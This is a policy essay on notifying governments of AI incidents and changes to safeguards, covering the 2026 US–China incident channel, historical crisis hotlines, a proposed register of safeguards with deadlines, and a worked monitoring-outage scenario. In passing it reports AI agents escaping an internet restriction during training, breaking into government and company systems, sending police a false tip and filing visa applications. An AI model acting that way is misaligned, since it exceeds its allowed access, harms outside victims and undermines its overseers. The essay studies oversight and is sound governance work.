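OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. For a government worried about these models, the restart mattered more than the pause because it brought the risk back. Late news of a pause does little harm, since everyone is at least as safe for a while, but an official who hears of a restart afterwards has missed the chance to ask beforehand what has changed since the company thought it necessary to stop.

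Anthropic revealed its own precautions on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped using some of its riskier training environments. During the halt, the public could not have known that Anthropic thought this was necessary. It is unclear whether either company told any government about its pauses before telling the public. The European and American reporting rules, which centre on harm, published frameworks and new models, did not clearly require them to.

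OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access, and the company stopped that run. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. A foreign official relying on the news could not tell whether OpenAI was reacting to an incident five days earlier or to incidents from months before.

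OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. The Wall Street Journal first reported this on 28 September. British MPs questioned the company the following month. Tom Duff Gordon, who handles its policy in Europe, told them, "We found it didn't refuse enough, it hadn't progressed enough with alignment," according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*.

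## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Each government's official text describes the channel in one sentence, and by early December neither government seems to have announced that it was working. Most warnings would have to start inside companies, and that summer OpenAI had taken 83 days to tell Australia, an American ally, about a break-in at a government website.

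### Two versions of the agreement

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, met at the White House on 24 September. Their summit produced no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. The terms come from a White House fact sheet of 25 September and a text the Chinese State Council published the next day, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

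| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on establishing them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

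"Superintelligence" usually means a machine far more capable than any human. The White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, because Trump dislikes the older term. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI". The two governments probably mean the same technology. But an American official who wanted to avoid sending a notice could argue that a fairly ordinary agent wasn't super intelligence, and a shared definition would prevent that.

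### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The idea was at least two years old. Ruhl (2024) proposed such a hotline in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, shortly after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That meeting was the last official AI dialogue for more than two years, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

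Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. At the time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. By September, after a summer in which companies' own AI agents had broken into other people's computers, his aim had shifted to having the two governments tell each other about incidents.

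Bessent announced the proposal on 20 September, after talks in New York with He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier for economic policy. Bessent called it a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent* that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out American limits on chip exports and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. Beijing accepted the proposal within a week.

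On 10 November Bessent said in a speech that the United States and China would have a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) adds that the channel would cover incidents involving each country's own models, and that Bessent gave no start date.

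The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. Xi called for closer communication to prevent AI risks, while Trump told the wider summit that he opposed any "globalist" regulation, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Veja expected the two sides to settle the channel's details within days. The next day Bessent instead announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He did not mention the incident channel in the remarks reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

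### What remains undefined

Neither September text defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected the governments to focus on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. A break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare portal, but on a Chinese website, would require a notice under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's standard.

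Triolo's version gives earlier warning but produces many more messages. OpenAI alone has informed over 100 organisations about what its agents did. That volume would be manageable if duty officers handled most notices as routine and woke their superiors only for the kind of harm Chan describes. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should reach both leaders quickly. Such urgency is warranted, according to *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026), because the 2022 American nuclear policy suggests that the United States might answer some non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks, with nuclear weapons.

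Sisson divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. Neither government is likely to give notice of an attack it ordered, so among deliberate attacks, the channel would mostly help with those by criminals and other third parties.

Bessent's phrase about each country's own models is also hard to apply because anyone can download some of the best Chinese models. If a criminal in Texas used one to attack a bank in Shanghai, each government could say the other should have sent the notice.

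It is also unclear who would answer the line. Bessent leads American policy towards China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, so the US Treasury and a Chinese vice premier for economic policy have handled much of the negotiation. But The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that AI is formally the responsibility of the foreign ministry's arms control department in China. In Washington, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share it, according to the same article. Triolo thinks the channel would need its own technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators.

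Those staff would have little to send unless companies told them what had happened. Triolo says that both countries therefore first need domestic rules requiring the large developers to report serious incidents, and then a threshold for telling each other. Al-Sayed considers a copy of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which link Washington and Moscow, pointless without state regulation of the companies. Those centers carry information that governments hold about their own forces, whereas private companies do the most advanced AI research.

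She is right about where the information is, but "pointless" seems too strong. A government that has been attacked could use the channel to ask whether the other side knows anything, and an American official could then call the main developers. That would work badly if a company didn't want to answer or hadn't noticed anything wrong, but it would be better than guessing.

Finally, both texts refer only to incidents. If a company switched off a filter, or resumed training it had paused as too dangerous, nobody would have to tell the other country unless something then went wrong. The planned exchange on testing methods might cover such changes in general terms, but not on the day they happened. When OpenAI restarted its largest training run in August, Chinese officials had no more right to advance notice than Australian officials did.

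Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries also lack a common understanding of how to respond to a notice, so one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. EconoTimes reported his argument in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### The record of earlier lines

The United States and China already have direct lines, but China has often not answered them. The two presidents have had one since 1998. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts when American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. President Jiang Zemin took Bill Clinton's call about a week later. In 2008, the two defence ministries agreed to set up their own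 telephone link. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, who refused.

The regular military talks have been just as easy to interrupt. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Three days after she landed, China cancelled talks between the two countries' regional commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the meetings on safety at sea. Military contacts resumed only after Xi and President Joe Biden met in California in November 2023. In July 2024 China also suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. That suspension is a bad sign for the AI channel if the foreign ministry's arms control department runs it.

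Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes the unanswered calls to how the Chinese system makes decisions. She wrote that nobody in it wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has agreed on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Chinese officers have also argued that a reliable crisis line would encourage American ships and aircraft to take more risks near China. Freeman's explanation is more worrying for AI incidents, because it would apply even when both governments wanted to calm things down.

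China has been more willing to give notice of events it has planned. In September 2024 it notified the United States before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific. A junior official can send that kind of message because the leadership has already approved the test and the notice. Chinese duty officers might answer a hotline for AI incidents faster if their leaders had approved a few standard replies in advance, even just an acknowledgment that the message had arrived and China was investigating.

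Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts the relationship will support much more than the September summit produced. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation hard. A veteran American diplomat, writing in ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety*, says past talks turned into airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated matters.

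Kelly and her colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology conclude that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent forum based on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if they are held regularly, keep to a narrow subject and offer something useful to both sides. China cancelled the military talks in 2022 over Taiwan, so a regular schedule alone doesn't protect a forum from political disputes, but the talks resumed in April 2024.

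McGuire's doubts apply more to ambitious cooperation than to a communication line for incidents. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University points out that the two governments don't have to trust each other to use one, as long as they accept that they share some weaknesses. He recommends named contact points, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. None of these would require either side to slow its AI research.

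### An agent in a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an agent that finds its way onto the internet and into the network of a hospital in Chengdu, in south-western China. It locks the staff out of their patient records, and surgeons postpone operations. Before a warning could cross the Pacific, several people would have to pass it on:

1. The company's monitoring staff notice that the agent has left the test, and its security team works out whose computers it has reached.
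2. The company tells an American government office. If a patient has been hurt, California's law may give it 15 days, or 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger.
3. That office, which may belong to a state and not to the federal government, passes the report to whoever runs the channel in Washington.
4. Washington decides whether the incident is serious enough, and its lawyers and intelligence agencies agree on the wording.
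5. The Chinese duty officer confirms that the message is genuine and passes it to the leadership, the cyberspace regulator and the armed forces.
6. Somebody in China tells the hospital how to shut the agent out.

The hospital, meanwhile, would report the attack to its own government. China's rules on cyber incidents, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report serious incidents within four hours at most. Chinese investigators might therefore trace the attack to American computers long before anyone in Washington heard of it. Similarly, OpenAI realised that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

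For this reason the first message might well be a question from Beijing. To answer it quickly, Washington would need an emergency telephone number for each large developer, and each developer would need someone on duty who could stop its agents. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, who wants a military hotline for AI incidents, has suggested that a government could say at that stage that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. He considers speed important because one country's defensive AI might respond automatically, and the other country might mistake that response for an attack.

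Both governments would have reasons to say as little as possible. Washington might not want to disclose what an unreleased model could do, or which software flaw it had used, particularly if American hospitals had the same flaw or American spies were exploiting it. Beijing would be reluctant to reveal how badly its hospitals were protected, how its investigators had traced the intruder, or which other networks were open to the same attack. The company would also be concerned about lawsuits.

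If a Chinese AI agent disrupted an American hospital, Beijing would also worry that a frank notice would give Bessent evidence for his November claim that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks.

The recipient would also have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident. The sender could make the message more credible by including details the hospital could check and use, such as the addresses the agent was connecting from and when the company shut it down. The sender could provide these details without naming the model or explaining how it got in.

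## What the cases share and what notice of AI safety changes would require

The table compares the nine cases. The last column gives what happened when a crisis or an incident put each arrangement under pressure.

| Case | Promise | Trigger | Timing | Channel | Outcome under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts agreement, 1957 | Share intelligence of a coming war | A government concludes that hostilities threaten the NATO area | Automatic, by the fastest means | Enciphered network between three capitals | Worked when cables broke in 1959; probably unused in October 1962 |
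| NORAD readiness, 1959 | Joint consent to some increases | "Factors of overriding political significance" | Before the increase | Chiefs of staff and political authorities | American forces moved first in 1962; Canada took two days |
| American alert, 1973 | Nothing on alerts | None | None | Cable to the American mission at NATO | Most allies heard over seven hours late |
| Combined command in Korea, 1978 | Joint approval of DEFCON 3; notice of withdrawn units | Change of DEFCON; withdrawal of units | Before the change | Combined headquarters | Korean officers broke the notice rule in 1979; it probably did not apply in 2024 |
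| Nuclear adversaries, since 1963 | Notice of accidents, launches and exercises | Listed events, but no alerts | From immediately to 60 days ahead | Hotlines, Risk Reduction Centers, embassies | Launch notices continued; alerts and accidents often went unreported |
| American nuclear plants, since 1980 | Report lost safety; ask before weakening some safeguards | Instrument readings and listed events | 15 minutes to 8 hours for urgent reports | Dedicated line to a duty officer | No accident like Three Mile Island has tested the rules since |
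| AI reporting laws, since 2025 | Report incidents; disclose new frameworks | Mostly harm, a new model or a new framework | 24 hours to 30 days | Regulators and company websites | Little tested; a switched-off filter would probably go unreported |
| AI incidents and pauses, 2026 | Mostly nothing binding | The company's judgement | None | Emails and blog posts | Australia heard after 83 days |
| US–China channel, 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | No known use |

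### Four claims tested against the cases

The sender's own interest explains more of these cases than whether the notices were routine. Notices of missile tests, for example, also protect the country that sends them. Routine notices do seem to survive crises better than notices that an official has to decide to send. Russia kept announcing its missile tests to Washington during the war in Ukraine, and India and Pakistan exchanged lists of nuclear sites months after fighting each other. But Russia stopped thousands of routine New START notices in a day, and India chose to send a flood warning in August 2025 while refusing to share data under the suspended Indus Waters Treaty.

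Ottawa's two-hour delay in 1958 and Norway's rocket notice of 1995 suggest that notices get stuck mostly inside the receiving organisation, but in the worst cases the sender lost more time than the recipient. A slow line was not the main problem in any of the cases. At Three Mile Island, the operators took almost three hours to declare an emergency, and the regulator's answering service added another 40 minutes. Kissinger waited about six hours before he cabled NATO in 1973. OpenAI took 83 days to notify Australia, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

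A party that decides alone often tells the others late, as Washington did in 1973 and the AI companies did with their pauses. But Kennedy, who wanted Macmillan's support, warned him at least a day before announcing the blockade of Cuba. The Korean army, which had recently heard General Wickham's protests, reported its troop withdrawals in May 1980. An American reactor operator who breaks a licence condition in an emergency also decides alone, but must report to a regulator within an hour. Parties are late mainly when they expect an objection and no rule requires prompt notice.

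Vague triggers for notification more often give a reluctant sender an excuse to say nothing than cause a quarrel. India could argue in 2022 that its stray missile fell outside every agreement with Pakistan, and Russia could make a similar argument about the ruthenium cloud of 2017. Vague triggers did cause a quarrel in December 1958, when Canada sent the first message over the allies' alert network. But the 1963 hotline had no trigger at all, and the United States still used it to good effect in 1967. A clear rule didn't prevent the Korean quarrel of 1979 either.

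Nine cases can't prove much, particularly since failures leave more records than successes. They still suggest that a notice of changed AI safeguards should have a measurable trigger, a time limit that starts before anyone has interpreted the evidence, and some benefit for the company that sends it.

### Which changes count

Suppose a developer and a government agree on a register of the fifteen or so safeguards on which the developer's case for releasing its models depends. Each entry describes what the safeguard does and which measurement shows that it has stopped working. One entry might be misuse monitoring, the software that scans conversations for signs that a user is planning something dangerous. The developer would have to report if the software scanned fewer than 95 per cent of conversations in any hour. Nuclear plants use a similar list of readings.

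The developer would report whenever it weakened, suspended, restored or strengthened a safeguard on the register, or lost one through a fault. Resuming training it had paused as too risky would count as weakening a safeguard.

None of these triggers requires harm to have occurred. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) criticise the EU's AI Act and California's law for mostly waiting until it has. They argue that a company may know its model has been stolen without knowing what the thief does with it. They propose a short list of events that always require escalation, modelled on the World Health Organization's rule for diseases such as smallpox. They tried their criteria on ten incidents and found them reliable for sudden, severe ones. This is weak evidence because they tested criteria they had written themselves. The criteria also excluded three incidents,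 including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Their argument about theft doesn't depend on that test.

The limits on the register should also leave a margin of safety. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a hypothetical government-led project, recommends requiring a report well before a risk becomes unacceptable. A company could then report that monitoring had dropped to 90 per cent without admitting that its model had become unsafe.

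### Deadlines

| Change | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Planned weakening or suspension, or resuming paused work | Two working days before |
| Unplanned weakening or loss | One hour after the first alarm |
| Restored safeguard | Four hours after it passes a test |
| Strengthened safeguard, or a pause, because of a newly found danger | 24 hours |
| Any other strengthening | Monthly summary |

Two working days give officials time to ask what will replace the safeguard, and are little burden to a company that has already planned the change. After an alarm, an engineer has an hour to rule out a faulty gauge. If the safeguard is working again by then, the company can report the loss in its monthly summary. Nuclear operators get no such grace period, but short software faults are common, and a government could do little about most of them in an hour. The company would have to send a notice if the same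 cause led to three short losses in a month. Gomez and colleagues point out that European financial firms already have to add up related faults in a similar way.

Notice is useful even when a company strengthens a safeguard. A company that suddenly pauses its training has probably found a problem, and other developers may have the same one.

The period for giving notice has to start with the alarm, because a company that could wait for its own conclusion could also put off reaching one. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which proposes that states disclose certain military uses of AI, acknowledges that under its own scheme a government could avoid the duty by never making the finding that triggers it. The paper therefore proposes requiring notice when someone authorises the operation. Notice of planned changes to a safeguard can work the same way, since an engineer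 has to approve them. For unplanned losses, the company's computers could send the government an automatic signal every ten minutes as long as each safeguard stayed within its limit, and an official would telephone the company if the signal stopped.

A reporting deadline doesn't speed up detection. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A one-hour reporting deadline would have cut only days from a delay of more than two months. Every notice should therefore state when the safeguard failed and when the first alarm came, so the government can see whether detection or reporting needs to be faster.

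### The people and the form

Each side would name a duty officer for every hour of the week. The company's officer must be able to send a notice without first asking its lawyers or chief executive.

It isn't obvious who in Washington should receive the notice. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine offices and agencies with something to contribute and finds none clearly in charge. The federal centre that tests AI models has the expertise, but in November 2026 it had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It might be better for CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to receive notices overnight, with the centre's specialists on call.

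The company's officer would telephone and then send a written form over an encrypted link. The government's officer would call back on a number agreed in advance, to guard against hoaxes. If nobody acknowledged the notice within 15 minutes, the company would call the next person on the list. An email isn't enough, as OpenAI's warning to Australia showed when it sat in a public inbox for almost 36 hours.

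The form needs only a few fields:

- whether this is an exercise
- the safeguard and the kind of change
- the time of the failure, of the first alarm and of sending, all in UTC
- the services and countries affected, and whether the services are still running
- which other safeguards still work
- the cause and any known misuse
- the expected repair time and the time of the next update
- the duty officer's name and number

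The company would mark its statements as confirmed, believed or unknown. Waiting for certainty wouldn't guarantee accuracy, as OpenAI's email to Australia showed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) suggests making facts that are hard to assess at first, such as the number of users harmed, optional or leaving them for a later report. It notes that the European Commission already asks only for a likely cause at the start.

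### Exceptions, secrets and drills

Waiting two days would sometimes be dangerous. If intruders were using a flaw in the monitoring software to read customers' conversations, the company should switch the software off at once. A named senior manager would approve this, and the duty officer would report it within an hour. Unlike the exception in START I, this one would still require notice, though with a shorter notice period.

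The notice should state what has stopped working and leave out how it worked. Only named officials would have access, and the government would keep the notices out of public records for an agreed period. Paul Triolo similarly says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the durability of the US–China channel would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Companies also have to consider that an official who reads their notices may later work for a competitor.

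The two sides would test the line every month and hold two full drills a year, one of them at night and without warning. Every practice notice would begin with the word "exercise", to avoid a mix-up like Slovenia's in 2008. American agencies have recommended drills to AI companies, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. SecurityWeek reported that in an earlier exercise, more than 50 experts from government and industry met at a Microsoft building in Virginia to rehearse their response to an AI security incident. A meeting like that tests people's judgement, but not whether someone would answer a call in the middle of the night.

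### Allies and permission

People in other countries rely on the same safeguards, so the government that receives a notice should pass a short version to an agreed list of allies within four hours, unless a minister signs an order to hold it back. In October 1973, America's allies learned of the American alert only after Kissinger decided to tell them.

If a model has broken into someone else's computers, the company should also tell the owner directly. An executive at the security company Mitiga complains in the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the American guidance addresses only the companies that run the agents. About half of the roughly 30 episodes he describes affected an outside organisation.

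For most changes, the government should have no power to refuse. It should have that power in two situations, because in both the public is better protected while the company waits for the government's decision. If a company planned to switch off one of the three or four safeguards against mass casualties, the government could object during the two days' notice, and the change would have to wait. If any safeguard on the register failed unexpectedly, the company could keep the service running for 24 hours but would then need the government's agreement to continue. American reactors have a similar limit on running without a backup pump.

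If the government had a veto, officials could share the blame for decisions they barely understood, as the United States did after it learned of Korean troop movements near Kwangju. Companies might describe a suspension as a minor adjustment to avoid asking for approval. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a few safeguards but not for every filter a company adjusts. The veto would need a law, because a company could leave a voluntary arrangement as soon as the government refused something.

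### Thirty-six hours without monitoring

Suppose a company runs a popular chatbot. At 18:00 UTC on a Friday, a faulty software update stops conversations from reaching its misuse monitoring, but the chatbot stays in service. An alarm goes off at 18:20. The duty officer sends the first notice at 19:05, 15 minutes before the deadline.

> THIS IS NOT AN EXERCISE. This is our first notice, sent Friday at 19:05 UTC. We have lost safeguard 4, misuse monitoring, on our public chatbot, which is still running in all countries. We did not plan this. We believe the monitoring failed at about 18:00, and we have confirmed that the first alarm came at 18:20. We have confirmed that safeguard 1, the filter on biological weapons, still works, and we believe that safeguard 5, automatic suspension of suspicious accounts, does too. We do not know the cause and have not ruled out an attack. We also do not know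 whether anyone has misused the chatbot since the failure or how long the repair will take. We will send the next update by Saturday at 07:00. The duty officer is the first name on the agreed list.

The government knows little at this point, but the outage will last almost 35 more hours. Its duty officer can ask other developers whether they have lost their monitoring too, which would suggest an attack or a fault in shared software. She can warn the agencies that watch for cyberattacks and send the short version to allies. If intelligence officers already suspect that somebody is using the chatbot to prepare an attack, the government can ask the company to take it offline that evening.

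> We are sending this update on Saturday at 07:00 UTC. We have confirmed that our own software update on Friday at 18:00 caused the monitoring failure, and we have found no sign of an attack. We are correcting our earlier report on safeguard 5, which is not working. It depends on the monitoring and stopped at the same time. We have stored all conversations since Friday 21:00 and can scan them later, but we have lost those from the first three hours. We believe the repair will be done by Sunday 06:00. Our 24 hours end today at 18:00, and we ask to keep the chatbot running until Sunday 12:00. Until then, we would accept no new accounts and switch off the tools that let the chatbot run code.

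The government has 11 hours to agree, refuse or set conditions. The correction matters because the company can no longer stop suspicious users automatically. At 14:00 the government agrees on condition that the company blocks every account its monitoring flagged in the past month. If the government had refused, the company would have had four hours to take the chatbot offline.

> **Closing notice, sent Sunday 07:30 UTC.** We restored safeguards 4 and 5 at 06:00, after 36 hours. By 07:10, the monitoring had caught all 200 conversations we planted to test it. We will finish scanning stored conversations by Tuesday 18:00. The only misuse we have found so far came from two accounts that repeatedly asked how to break into a water company's computers, and we are sending the details separately. We do not know whether there was any misuse between 18:00 and 21:00 on Friday. The temporary limits end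 today at 12:00.

The government can now warn the water company and tell its allies that the monitoring is back. It can ask the AI company to keep the temporary limits until it has scanned the stored conversations. It can also ask why the company lost the conversations from the first three hours, which nobody will ever be able to check.

Today, none of the American state laws would clearly require the company to send any of these notices. Federal guidance from October 2026 recommends a shutdown policy for when monitoring fails, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. But the guidance is voluntary, and it mainly covers models in training or testing, not a chatbot the public is using.

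### What governments and researchers have proposed

American officials began to press for incident reports in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, set up to coordinate AI policy, said companies must disclose incidents "immediately" and that this was "not optional". The statement gave no deadline in hours, and Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) note in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that it did not make clear what penalties a company would face.

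A week later, three federal agencies published the voluntary guidance. It asks companies to report "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. Hoefer points out that these count even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near-misses, events that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident. Losing the ability to monitor a powerful agent might count as a near-miss, but a company could easily argue that it doesn't.

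By 12 November the official designing the reporting process had described his progress on national standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, write that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and that two bills on the subject have stalled in Congress. Elsewhere, 78 of the 105 entries on serious-incident reporting in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) record that a rule is missing.

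Researchers and companies disagree about near-misses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wants governments to define reportable incidents narrowly. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that voluntary sharing suits near-misses better. The forum's members have had an agreement to share information about threats and weaknesses since March 2025. But they have so far shared it with each other, and the forum was still exploring how to include governments, so a government can't rely on that agreement to learn about a suspended safeguard.

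Two proposals come closer to covering safeguards that have not failed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) discusses having companies tell authorities how they protect models used only internally and how many changes to their training systems a human expert reviews. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). These disclosures would give the government a record to compare with later notices, but not prompt notice of a change.

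*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would have companies notify an agency quickly. Speed matters more in this plan because the agency is supposed to act on the notice, coordinating containment if necessary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine cases from other dangerous industries and lists the choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and whether the reporter stays anonymous.

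Some developers had already made their own promises. In 2025 Anthropic said it would notify a relevant part of the American government if a model needed more than its second level of protection, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). Google DeepMind said only that it would "aim to share" information with governments about a model that posed a serious uncontrolled risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored such wording at 50 per cent because it was vague. These promises cover models that become more dangerous, not the weakening of safeguards that the register would cover.

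Some of these ideas have been tried or proposed before. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government about their plans to train the most powerful models and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier proposed an independent agency to investigate serious AI incidents.

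Most proposals for rival governments are confidence-building measures, which don't require either side to limit its technology. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that it may be too early for arms control, partly because private companies lead the research and the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. In 2024, Ruhl suggested the 1963 hotline and the 1971 accidents agreement as models for Washington and Beijing.

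Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, recommend a voluntary channel between civilian agencies, limited to technical facts and kept in regular use. They note that a call on the existing military telephone link requires 48 hours' notice, so the link would be useless in a fast-moving incident. Godek and Elmgren would add joint reviews after an incident. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a possible first stage in which both countries also promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

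A notice that a company's monitoring has failed would be much more useful to a rival government than news of an accident. The arrangement described above should therefore extend no further than allies for now, and the American-Chinese channel should carry only reports of incidents that could affect the other country.

### Objections

Officials could receive so many notices that they stop reading them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions would bury the serious reports, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also mentions possible reporting fatigue. The register is meant to prevent this. If ten developers each listed 15 safeguards and reported two changes a year to each, the government would receive 300 first notices a year. With an update and a closing notice for each, the total would be only two or three messages a day. This estimate could be far too low,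 so the two sides should review the register after six months and drop any entry that produces only trivial notices.

Companies also fear that their secrets will reach competitors. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) says this kind of fear has reduced reporting under the treaty banning biological weapons. The form requires little information that a rival could copy, but a leak could still do harm, because some companies' frameworks let them relax their own protections if a competitor does. A rival that heard about the 36-hour outage but not the repair might use it as an excuse to do so. Anyone who received the first notice should therefore also receive the closing one.

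The hardest objection to answer is that a company that doesn't look for problems has nothing to report. As Hoefer says, a candid notice can also become evidence against the company that wrote it. European aviation rules offer a partial answer. They require reports of safety problems but also require authorities to remove identifying details, and they generally protect people who report honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* takes this as proof that a duty to report can coexist with lenient treatment.

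The American government has been moving in this direction. In October its task force threatened companies that reported late, but in November its officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk. Meanwhile, a 2015 law protecting companies that share information about digital threats was due to expire in December, CNA reported.

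Protection should cover only the notice. If the outage let somebody attack the water company, the victims should still be able to sue over the harm, though they couldn't use the notice as evidence. Leniency also does little about a company that never installed an alarm. The automatic signal would help, because a safeguard without working measurements couldn't produce one. Outside auditors could also help by comparing a company's alarm records with the notices it sent. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

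Finally, a notice could show attackers when a company is vulnerable, though how much this matters depends on the safeguard. Anyone can discover that a filter is off by asking the chatbot a forbidden question, so keeping this secret offers little protection. But users can't see monitoring, so an attacker would probably not know it had failed unless someone told him. Notices about monitoring should therefore go to fewer people, and allies might receive only the time of the outage and the name of the service until the repair is complete. The company could then tell the public, perhaps within 30 days, since the information would no longer help an attacker but could still help customers decide whether to trust the service.
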